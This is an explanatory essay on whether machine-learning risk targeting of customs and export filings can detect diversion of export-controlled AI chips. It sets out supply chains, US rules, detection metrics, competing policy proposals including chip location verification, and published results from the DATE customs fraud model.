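# Can Machine Learning Risk Targeting Reliably Police AI Hardware Supply Chains?

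## How AI hardware moves and how shipments are scored for risk

Risk targeting means choosing which shipments to inspect by estimating how likely each is to break the rules. Customs and export-control agencies depend on it because they can open only a small part of what crosses their borders. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual inspection rate at roughly 1 to 5 per cent of imports. A set of written rules or a trained machine learning model gives every shipment a risk score, officers examine the highest-scoring shipments, and nearly everything else goes through unopened.

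AI hardware is a recent candidate for such scoring. Developers train and run AI models mostly on specialised chips, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China and a number of other countries. Some of these chips still get there through diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

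Customs agencies built their scoring systems mainly to find importers who underpay duty, and most published tests of the models concern that problem. How much of the method applies to AI chips depends on the route the hardware takes and on what officials can see along it.

### From the fabrication plant to the data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, most often from the US company Nvidia. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the silicon, and a packaging company joins it to memory and tests the result. Server makers mount the chips on boards and build them into servers, often eight to a machine, in factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. The biggest cloud companies buy in bulk from the server makers. Smaller customers buy from distributors and resellers, who may sell to one another first. A freight forwarder then arranges transport to the data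 centre and often completes the customs papers for the shipper.

The supply chain is narrow at the top, where *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips. It widens further down, and control weakens. US regulations already require exporters to trace end users down the chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) still finds enforcement gaps at the resellers and distributors in the middle.

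Customs authorities see this chain only where it crosses a border. When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its forwarder files an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System. The main readers are the Census Bureau, which compiles trade statistics; Customs and Border Protection, which polices the ports; and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Department of Commerce. In other countries, the local customs authority receives the paperwork.

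| Movement | Filing | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go from a packaging plant to a server factory abroad | Export declaration, then import declaration | Customs in the two countries |
| Servers leave the United States | Automated Export System filing | Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection, BIS |
| Servers arrive in the buyer's country | Import declaration | Customs in that country |
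| The buyer sends them on to another country | New export and import declarations | Customs in those two countries |
| Servers change hands inside one country | None | No customs authority |

The US filing is brief. In a January 2026 rule, BIS estimated that each submission takes three minutes (Federal Register, 2026). Many servers never require one. A machine built in Taiwan and sold to a company in Malaysia does not enter the United States, so Taiwanese and Malaysian officers see its paperwork but American officers do not. US law still covers the machine because it applies to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. The government with the strongest interest in the shipment can therefore have no record of it, while the record is held by officers whose first duty is to collect their own country's revenue and enforce its laws.

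*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study by Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides the smuggling route into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment (moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination). Scoring shipments at the port of departure applies to the middle of this route, after the purchase but before the goods travel onward.

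### What the United States restricts in late 2026

Whether an export needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, destination country, end user and end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an industry guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The newest rules for AI chips date from 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the agency judges to "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is already a crude form of risk targeting, with the destination country as the only variable. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

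The same rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries on three standing US lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). One of the lists covers states under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies with headquarters in those states or in Macau need a licence wherever they take delivery, and the November rule extends control to data centres that rent them large amounts of compute remotely. It also removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into three licensing tiers. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, but the text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for more than a year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

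For sales to China itself, how BIS reviews a license application depends on the chip's performance. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from every shipment. A licensed H200 bound for China therefore has to pass through the United States and have an export filing, while a smuggled one need not do either.

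### Why AI governance proposals depend on knowing where chips are

Governments might track AI chips to enforce export controls or to regulate AI development itself, by national law or by treaty. They cannot easily see an algorithm or a training run from outside, but frontier training takes thousands of chips that come from a handful of factories. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration a governance asset because inspectors can count new chips as they enter the market from these few sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares chip tracking with monitoring data centre construction and recommends both. It favours tracking for treaties, since a state acting in bad faith could build data centres in secret or spread training over many sites.

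Most of the proposals centre on a registry. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the manufacturer gives each chip a cryptographic identifier, and a central database records its owners, declared uses and every transfer between organisations or across borders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a chain of custody to nuclear material accounting and judges it feasible in the near term. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. It argues that random audits would probably suffice, because a data centre fit for frontier training needs so many chips that a large diversion would show up in a sample.

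All of these are designs on paper, and they share the weakness that a registry records only the transfers people report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a developer would need large-scale smuggling or fabrication to stay outside the registry, and treats that as a serious obstacle. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, holds that smuggling to China has probably already reached a scale that significantly undermines US controls. If so, a registry needs an outside check on unreported transfers. Customs data is an obvious source, since it already exists and covers goods whose owners would never volunteer for a registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes trade-data analysis as deployable now, ahead of the registry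 itself.

### Undervaluation, smuggling and diversion

People often use "customs fraud" and "smuggling" for three offences that leave quite different evidence.

Undervaluation is a tax offence. The goods and the buyer are legal, but the importer declares a price below the true one, or a cheaper category of goods, to pay less duty. An officer who opens the crate and compares the contents with the declaration, or with market prices, can usually tell on the spot whether the declaration is false and charge any unpaid duty.

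Smuggling of prohibited goods means importing goods that are banned for everyone, such as narcotics, or hiding goods from customs altogether. In both cases, the goods themselves are proof of smuggling.

In diversion, the offence lies in who ends up with the goods. The goods themselves are legal, the seller may have sold them lawfully, and the crate may hold exactly what the label describes. Suppose a reseller obtains a licence to send 20 servers to a data centre company in Malaysia. The US export filing gives the right product, value, licence and consignee, and the Malaysian import declaration matches it. Months later, the Malaysian company sells the servers to a local trading firm, which sells them to a Chinese laboratory. If the laboratory runs them in Malaysia, nobody files anything further. If the trading firm ships them to China, it may again describe them correctly, as servers from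 a Malaysian seller. Every document can look accurate to the officer who reads it, and no single customs authority has records of both the original export and the final delivery.

Some diversion happens within a single country, where a port inspection would not detect it. Morrison Foerster reports a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List, the US register of parties that need special licences. BIS can look for such cases with an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the party the exporter named.

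The categories overlap in practice. A diverter who fears questions may also lie about the goods, and prosecutors say one network relabelled AI chips and declared them as "adapters". An officer can detect that kind of lie by opening the box, and these are the diversion cases that scoring systems designed for ordinary customs fraud are most likely to catch.

### How a shipment gets its score

Scoring starts from the fields of the declaration, which typically include the importer's identity, the HS code (the internationally standardised number that classifies a good), the declared value, quantity and weight, the countries of origin and dispatch, and the shipping agent.

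Analysts turn the fields into features, which are numbers that might separate honest declarations from dishonest ones. One common feature is price per kilogram. A 100-kilogram consignment declared at $50,000 comes to $500 per kilogram, which looks odd if other goods under the same code average $2,000. Another feature is past conduct. *Inspecting less to inspect better* (Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues, 2012) describes how customs administrations in West Africa calculate it. They divide an importer's fraudulent declarations by all its declarations over a given period, so an importer with 6 fraudulent declarations out of 200 gets 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same calculation works for each HS code, country of origin and shipping agent.

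The next step combines the features. The simplest systems take the highest of these rates, or an average with weights that officials choose. With weights of 0.5 for the importer, 0.3 for the HS code and 0.2 for the origin, rates of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.05 give a score of 0.055. A statistical model replaces the officials' weights with estimates from past cases. The version that Geourjon and colleagues set out is

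Pr(fraud) = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₙfₙ + ε

where each f is the past fraud rate for one criterion, each β is the weight that best fits the historical record, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the criteria fail to explain. Fixed rules can also do the job without any arithmetic of this kind. Mali, for instance, graded importers, HS codes and origins as low, medium or high risk, and sent a declaration to the strictest channel when two of the grades were high.

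Machine learning models also find combinations of fields that no official thought to write down, such as a particular agent with a particular product and price range. DATE, the model that Kim and colleagues build on, predicts how likely each item is to be fraudulent and how much extra duty an inspection would bring in.

Customs agencies then use the score to decide how to treat each shipment. In Senegal, the inspection company Cotecna ran a system with five channels for goods that arrived with a Cotecna certificate. Blue meant automatic release, green a document check, yellow an inspection at the importer's premises, orange a scan and a document check, and red a physical search. Other agencies rank declarations by risk and work down from the highest until no more officers are available.

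Officers record the outcome of each inspection as a label, which is added to the training data. Kim and colleagues simulate this as a weekly cycle. If 10,000 declarations arrive in a week and the inspection rate is 5 per cent, the system picks 500, officers label them, and the model trains again on its old data plus those 500. It learns nothing about fraud from the other 9,500, because nobody knows which of them were honest. A model that selects only shipments resembling known fraud can miss a new kind indefinitely. Many customs offices therefore reserve some inspections for exploration, which means inspecting shipments chosen at random, or ones the model is uncertain about, in order to learn. Geourjon and colleagues want a significant share of inspections to be random because traders and corrupt officials who work out the selection criteria can otherwise adjust their behaviour to avoid being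 selected.

This procedure isn't specific to duty fraud, so an agency could already use it on server shipments, but the inputs would be poorer. A front company set up for a single deal has no past violations to count. Senegal planned to send all occasional importers' shipments for detailed inspection. A similar rule would stop shipments from many front companies, but the inspecting officer would find genuine servers. Revenue prediction would also serve little purpose, because under a World Trade Organization agreement most large trading economies charge no duty on computers and semiconductors. Importers of AI servers there have little to gain by undervaluing them, so the price signals that duty-fraud models use may be weak or absent.

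### Measuring how well a score works

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 shipments, 20 are illicit. A scoring system flags 50, and officers inspect them all and find 10 illicit.

| | Illicit | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and inspected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Released | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all shipments that are illicit, 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The inspection rate is 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged shipments that prove illicit, 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of illicit shipments that the system flags, 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of lawful shipments that the system flags, 40 out of 980, or about 4 per cent.

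Precision and the false positive rate are easy to mix up, because both involve the 40 lawful shipments that officers opened for nothing. From the traders' side the system looks gentle, since it bothers only one honest shipper in 25. From the officers' side, four searches in five come up empty. One equation ties the measures together:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ inspection rate

With the figures above, precision is 0.5 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 20 per cent. Officers who picked 50 shipments at random would expect to find one illicit shipment, a precision of 2 per cent, so the score makes each inspection ten times as productive. Geourjon and colleagues report that officers in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, who searched large numbers of containers with little selection, generally detected fraud in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

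Accuracy, the share of all shipments classified correctly, is close to useless for this work. The system in the example classifies 950 of 1,000 shipments correctly, or 95 per cent, but a system that flagged nothing would reach 98 per cent.

Recall is harder to measure because an agency's own records don't show how many violations it missed. The table includes ten illicit shipments in its "Released" row only because the example assumes they exist. A real agency knows only the results of its 50 inspections, and has to estimate the rest by opening some of the shipments it would otherwise have released. That takes many inspections when violations are rare. A random sample of 50 from the 950 released shipments would have only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten illicit ones.

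In diversion cases, the top row is doubtful too. Suppose the 50 flagged shipments are AI servers and 10 are going to prohibited users, but officers who open the crates can prove it for only two. The agency would record a precision of 4 per cent for a system whose true precision is 20 per cent. The other eight diverted shipments would enter the training data as lawful, and the next version of the model would learn not to flag similar ones.

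## Three views of what risk targeting can do

A risk score for AI hardware would have little data to work from and would learn from labels of doubtful accuracy. People who work on export controls disagree about how much that matters. Some expect better data and software to let a small agency find diversion before it happens. Others doubt that any score can work against offenders who are few, keep their paperwork in order and change their methods. A third group would put the main control at the chipmaker, at the sale or inside the chip rather than at the border. These groups overlap, and some people who want more risk targeting also give some of the best reasons to doubt it.

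### Better data for a small agency

The case for analytics began with the poor state of BIS's tools. For *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022), Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interviewed more than 50 officials, executives and technologists. They found that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main trade database held tens of billions of records, but parts of it crashed so often that running the same query twice could return different results. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it.

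Former officials told the researchers that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering one may take years. BIS analysts then need weeks or months more to add the company to the Entity List, and the evader can respond by creating another shell company.

CSIS proposed software that combines records that are now kept separately. In its example, an Eastern European company with ordinary-looking paperwork buys controlled goods and describes itself as a tractor manufacturer. A program compares company registries, shareholder lists and shipping records, finds that the company shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military, and refers it to an analyst. Working out which names in different records belong to the same or connected parties is called entity resolution. The proposal also included alerts when a Chinese company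 buys a licensed customer, links between US exports and likely re-exports from third countries, and an automatic risk score for foreign companies that may belong on the US lists.

Such a system scores companies, whereas a customs model scores declarations. That suits AI chips better, because in a diversion case the declaration can be accurate while the buyer is a front. The evidence for it also concerns hidden end users, so it is closer to chip diversion than any test on import duty, but it consists of interviews about what software might do. CSIS expected modest investments to make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive but did not show how it reached that figure. Raising analysis from 20% to 80% of officers' time would give them four times as many hours for it, so the rest of the gain would have to come from better or faster analysis. Accrete AI, a software company, helped pay for the report,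 which recommends that BIS buy technology from outside providers. The report recommends spending about $25 million a year in total, including on data, specialist staff and training.

AI chips also have an advantage over most controlled goods because few companies make them. CSIS judged that concentrated industries are easier to track than fragmented ones, and that large, expensive, durable products that need servicing are easier to track than cheap ones sold in bulk. An AI server fits the description of an easily tracked product much better than the small electronic components that investigators keep finding in Russian weapons.

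A narrower search raises the base rate. Suppose 10 million export filings include 100 diverted shipments, or 1 in 100,000. If all 100 are AI servers, and only 20,000 filings cover AI servers, officers who check only those filings face a base rate of 1 in 200. This works only while smugglers declare the servers as servers, since a relabelled server drops out of the narrower set. It also narrows only the range of goods, not the many resellers and distributors who handle them.

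Some of what CSIS described in 2022 has since changed. Matt Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than two decades there, saw a "significant step up" in its use of advanced analytics during the Biden administration, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. Borman now puts more stress on missing data. Until George W. Bush's second term, BIS had no good information on what actually left the United States under its licences, and exporters use only about half of the licences they get. Borman called closing that gap a "huge inflection point" and said the next would be knowing "what's leaving third countries and where is it going". The lack of data on exports from third countries is the central gap for AI hardware, since many servers never need a US filing. Borman added that BIS needs enough people to put the information together. Dozens of career officials had by then left US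 enforcement agencies.

BIS shares the ambition. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the bureau, told a House subcommittee in February that it would spend new money on staff, advanced analytics, international partnerships and training (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). He expected this to produce more leads, "more proactive investigations" and closer supervision of licensed goods abroad.

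*To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) gives the fullest account of what proactive work could involve. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer writing for the law and security site Lawfare, wants BIS to stop concentrating on punishing violations and instead "monitor, verify, and prevent". The CIA and the National Security Agency can map smuggling routes and expose shell companies in ways that BIS cannot, but BIS gets their findings late and in fragments, through emails and one-off briefings. Chung proposes placing about ten intelligence specialists inside BIS, which the agencies could arrange by agreement, without a new law or budget.

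These specialists could use Treasury data on suspicious payments to warn BIS about a buyer while the agency is still reviewing the buyer's licence application. They could use intelligence on ownership to add continuously to the Unverified List, a register of foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS cannot confirm. They could also play Chinese buyers, plan ways round the controls and pass the results to the officials who write the rules. Chung expects better information to make restrictions narrower as well as firmer. That would ease a conflict inside the Department of Commerce, which has to both promote American exports and restrict some of them. The proposed pilot has no results yet, but it would supply information that no customs declaration contains.

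### Doubts about rare, well-documented and adaptive diversion

No single author makes the whole case against relying on risk targeting. Researchers who study customs scoring make part of it, and supporters of better analytics make most of the rest when they describe the obstacles BIS faces.

Their first difficulty is paperwork. Chung concedes that the Unverified List depends on exporters collecting end-user statements, which adversaries "can easily game". A score based on those statements will rate a careful front company as safe. CSIS describes a Russian method in which buyers import finished goods that contain controlled chips and strip them for parts. Document checks miss this because the declaration is accurate and the offence begins after customs has released the goods. CSIS also warns that official trade figures rarely include illicit transactions.

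The rarer diverted shipments are among the filings searched, the lower a score's precision. In the earlier example of 100 diverted shipments, suppose a score catches half of them at an inspection rate of 5 per cent. Among 20,000 server filings, officers would open 1,000 shipments and find 50 diverted ones, a precision of 5 per cent. Among all 10 million filings, they would open 500,000 to find the same 50, a precision of 0.01 per cent. The score's usefulness therefore depends on how far officers can narrow the search beforehand. Both calculations assume that officers recognise a diverted server when they inspect it.

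Even good leads are of little use to an agency that cannot follow them up. CSIS reported in 2022 that BIS analysts, even with poor tools, already identified more suspicious companies than the staff could investigate. One interviewee thought that even 500 domestic criminal investigators would be overwhelmed. The researchers therefore asked for more staff as well as technology, adding $18.4 million a year for 48 more enforcement positions and $1.2 million for secure office space, which brought the total to $44.6 million.

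The shortage has outlasted the budget increases since then. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, staff from 299 positions to 669, and officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. He did not mention analytics in his prepared testimony. At the February hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove gave a lower figure for officers carrying out end-use checks abroad, saying that BIS had been operating with only 11, according to the news agency report *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026).

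A shortage of staff changes what analytics would have to achieve. Suppose BIS receives 1,000 leads a year and can investigate 300. If software raised the number of leads to 5,000, BIS could still investigate only 300, and it would uncover more violations only if the software helped it choose a better 300. An agency with too many leads therefore has a strong reason to use analytics to rank them and much less reason to use it to find more.

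Adaptation by evaders may be the hardest problem. Government officials asked CSIS not to detail the data sources that BIS uses or ought to use, because states that support evasion, including China and Russia, have changed their behaviour after BIS disclosures and even after academic reports. An interviewee said that as enforcement catches the easy cases, "your adversary has an incentive to get more sophisticated". Peters told Congress that violators exploit the bureau's small staff and use increasingly complex international networks to disguise what they are doing. Customs researchers worry about adaptation too, though less, which is why Geourjon and colleagues wanted some inspections to be random. But a state that wants AI chips may pay a great deal to get round each new check, whereas a trader who dodges import duty is only trying to save money.

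Supporters of analytics can partly answer that a shell company with a new name may keep an old address, director, phone number or bank, and that entity resolution is designed to find such links. Much then depends on whether evaders replace these details as readily as they replace names. Neither side offers measurements. The doubts come from officials' experience and from interviews, which give good reason to expect any risk score to miss some diversion but don't show how much.

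### Control at the factory, the sale or the chip

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants to move enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor". In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, he argues that US law has a gap because export controls aim to stop chips from leaving the country but do not stop a Chinese firm from buying them inside it. By the time anyone files an export declaration, the smuggler already has the goods, and prosecutors often charge only the evasion of customs controls. Burnham wants Congress to make sellers examine their customers more closely before the goods reach customs. He cites a March 2026 indictment over $2.5 billion of servers, in which the accused allegedly used warehouses of fake products to fool US authorities.

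This is mainly a proposal about the sale, despite the phrase about the factory floor. US rules have already moved in that direction. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by parties in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. It also requires companies that fabricate or package advanced logic chips to presume that the strictest AI chip controls apply unless they can show otherwise, and it removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a restricted destination. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

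Businesses object that they cannot do the government's intelligence work. An industry interviewee told CSIS that if officials do not want a company to deal with someone, they have to say so: "They can't just ask us to know that." The CSIS researchers agreed that no amount of private compliance could replace an agency that updates its lists quickly. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryan Powers (2026) writes that the Department of Commerce now stresses enforcement while engaging less with industry. The paper sets out steps to keep the resulting burden manageable.

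Another problem with control at the sale is that it is itself a form of risk targeting, with many of the same weaknesses. A seller that vets a customer uses ownership records and end-user statements to estimate how likely that customer is to break the rules. The seller knows the customer better than a customs officer who sees a single declaration, but it loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away.

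Controls built into the chip would avoid some of this because they do not depend on what anyone declares. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Support crosses party lines. Autumn Dorsey (2026) backs location checks in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, arguing that once advanced chips are sold, "we have no idea where they go".

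The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that officials could verify whether someone had diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism, and both location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items out beforehand.

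Congress is considering including the bill in its annual defence legislation. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster already plans a stricter measure for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

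The chip industry has given several reasons for opposing such measures, beginning with doubt that there was a problem to solve. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* reports that Peters has since told Congress, under direct questioning, that chip smuggling "is going on", which makes Huang's position hard to maintain.

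A second objection is that the bill's tracking requirements may not be technically feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In an earlier letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the association and other trade groups called them "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

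The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on its H100 chips. The fund also argues that the trade groups' demand for validation at global scale before the law takes effect can't be met, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. Congressman Foster's account of private talks with Nvidia supports the fund. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is one side's recollection, but it still makes the claim of infeasibility look weak.

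The commercial objection is stronger. Transformer reports that Nvidia fears losing sales because overseas customers will not trust hardware that discloses its location. Engineering cannot resolve that concern. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill makes some concessions by excluding consumer hardware, avoiding any suggestion of a compulsory kill switch and postponing more intrusive mechanisms until after a study. It is uncertain whether these would reassure foreign buyers.

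Location checks can also miss transfers within a country. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, says a check that times signals between a chip and a server would locate the chip only at the level of a country. It could reveal that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Malaysian company had sold one to a Chinese laboratory operating in Malaysia.

### Where the views part

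Nobody quoted here disputes that scoring can beat random selection for ordinary duty fraud. There is also wide agreement that BIS has too few people and that a flag should start an investigation, not decide it. The advocates of each approach do not reject the others outright. Burnham wants more enforcement agents as well as tougher checks on buyers, and Chung favours tools that verify where chips are. They differ over how far enforcement can rely on risk targeting, which depends on five things.

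The case for analytics depends first on whether the available records separate front companies from real ones accurately enough to guide scarce officers. None of its supporters reports precision or recall for AI chip diversion. Whether targeting is accurate enough depends partly on how common diversion is. If CNAS is right that smuggling already undermines the controls, diverted servers may make up a substantial share of the trade on certain routes. That would weaken the objection that diversion is rare, but not the objection that the papers look genuine.

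Both sides cite the same facts about workload. CSIS treats software as a way to multiply the work of a small staff, while sceptics expect more alerts to lengthen the backlog that Kessler described. Which side is right depends on how many investigator hours a false alarm takes up and whether a ranking can raise the share of investigations that succeed.

The argument over data is about whether the missing evidence exists anywhere. Borman proposes better information on exports from third countries, which would help when a server is correctly declared as it crosses a second border. If the buyer resells the server within the same country, there is no customs record of the resale to share. Chung would fill that gap with intelligence and payment records, while supporters of location checks would use signals from the hardware.

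Supporters of analytics think investigators can keep up as smugglers change their methods, by tracing connections and anticipating the next method. Doubters expect smugglers to adapt faster than an agency that needs months to list one company. Smugglers would also adapt to controls built into the chip, either by trying to defeat the location check or by leaving the chip in a permitted country and using it remotely.

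The last disagreement is about how much detection is enough, which depends on the purpose. For deterrence, the penalty matters as much as the rate of detection. Peters told Congress that the maximum financial penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If a smuggler makes a 50 per cent profit on a $10 million sale, a $20 million fine outweighs the $5 million profit, on average, only if the chance of detection and payment is above 25 per cent. Peters suggested at the hearing that penalties might begin at four times the value, according to *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions*, which would halve the threshold to 12.5 per cent. Prison and forfeiture would lower it further, and a front company abroad that never pays would raise it.

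An agency could reach such a figure and still miss most diverted chips. That might be tolerable if the aim is to make smuggling expensive and slow, but not under a treaty that limits AI training. Under such a treaty, a government needs to be confident that no rival has assembled a large secret cluster, and the chips that inspectors missed could be in one.

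## What tests of customs fraud models have found

Researchers have measured how well machine learning finds illicit shipments in customs records, but almost all of this work concerns importers who underpay duty. The best-known model is DATE, which predicts both whether a declaration is fraudulent and how much duty could be recovered. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) developed it with staff from the Nigeria Customs Service and the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs agencies. It performed very well on Nigerian data. Later researchers tried similar models in other countries, with fewer labeled declarations, and got results that ranged from excellent to barely useful.

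### How DATE scores a declaration

DATE begins with boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts declarations with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the gross weight exceeds 100 kilograms and then whether the quantity exceeds five. Boosting builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. DATE uses 100 trees, each with at most four tests in a row. Every declaration follows one path through each tree, and that path describes a combination of the declaration's features.

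An ordinary boosted model adds up the trees' predictions and stops there. DATE instead turns each combination into an embedding, a list of 16 numbers that training adjusts until they are useful for predicting fraud. Importers and HS codes get embeddings too. The model then applies attention, a technique that lets a neural network give some inputs more weight than others depending on the context. One attention layer relates the combinations to each other. Another weighs them for the particular importer and product, so that a low price per kilogram can count for more with used cars than with scrap metal. The result is a weighted sum,

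e = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₁₀₀s₁₀₀

where each s is the embedding of one combination and each α is its weight for this importer and HS code. The weights add up to 1.

DATE joins this sum to the embeddings of the importer and the HS code, and calculates two outputs from them: the probability that the declaration is fraudulent, and the extra duty. Training reduces the errors in both at once by minimising

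total error = fraud error + 10 × revenue error + a penalty for large parameters

An agency can rank its declarations by either output.

The model DATE gave a fraudulently declared used Toyota, worth $16,863, a fraud probability of 0.98. The evidence was in the declaration itself, and the features that weighed most included a tax bill below 0.18 per cent of the car's value. DATE gave another used Toyota, worth $4,673, a probability of 0.0001, with tax between 12.2 and 16.8 per cent of its value.

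### The result in Nigeria

The data covered about 1.9 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria inspected nearly all imports at the time, so almost every declaration had a label showing whether it was illicit. Few other countries could supply such a record. Kim and colleagues trained DATE on the first four years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24 per cent were illicit.

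Among the 1 per cent of declarations with the highest fraud probability, 92.7 per cent were illicit, and inspecting them would have recovered 45.0 per cent of the duty recoverable by full inspection. Among the 1 per cent with the highest expected revenue, 82.3 per cent were illicit, and inspecting them would have recovered 49.3 per cent of that duty. The paper's abstract presents the 92.7 and 49.3 per cent figures as one result, but they come from different rankings.

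The abstract does not give recall for illicit declarations, but it follows from the equation that links the measures:

recall = precision × inspection rate ÷ base rate = 0.927 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0224 = 0.41

The test year contained about 6,190 illicit declarations. If officers had inspected the 2,764 declarations ranked highest for fraud, they would have caught about 2,560 of the illicit ones, or 41 per cent, and released the other 3,630. Even a perfect ranking would have caught only 45 per cent, because there were more than twice as many illicit declarations as inspections. At an inspection rate of 5 per cent, DATE's recall rose to 86.5 per cent and its precision fell to 38.8 per cent.

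The results from the team's simpler comparison methods are more relevant to AI chips than the headline figures. Boosted trees alone reached a precision of 90.0 per cent in the top 1 per cent, so the neural network added little to fraud detection, though it raised the share of duty recovered from 24.6 to 45.0 per cent. Ranking importers by their past rate of fraud gave a precision of only 11.4 per cent. An anomaly detector, which learned the pattern of honest declarations and flagged unusual ones, reached 5.6 per cent.

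An agency that has almost no confirmed cases of diversion would have to rely on methods like those last two. Both did better than random selection, which would have had a precision of 2.24 per cent, but much worse than the models trained on examples of fraud. DATE's training data contained about 64,000 such examples.

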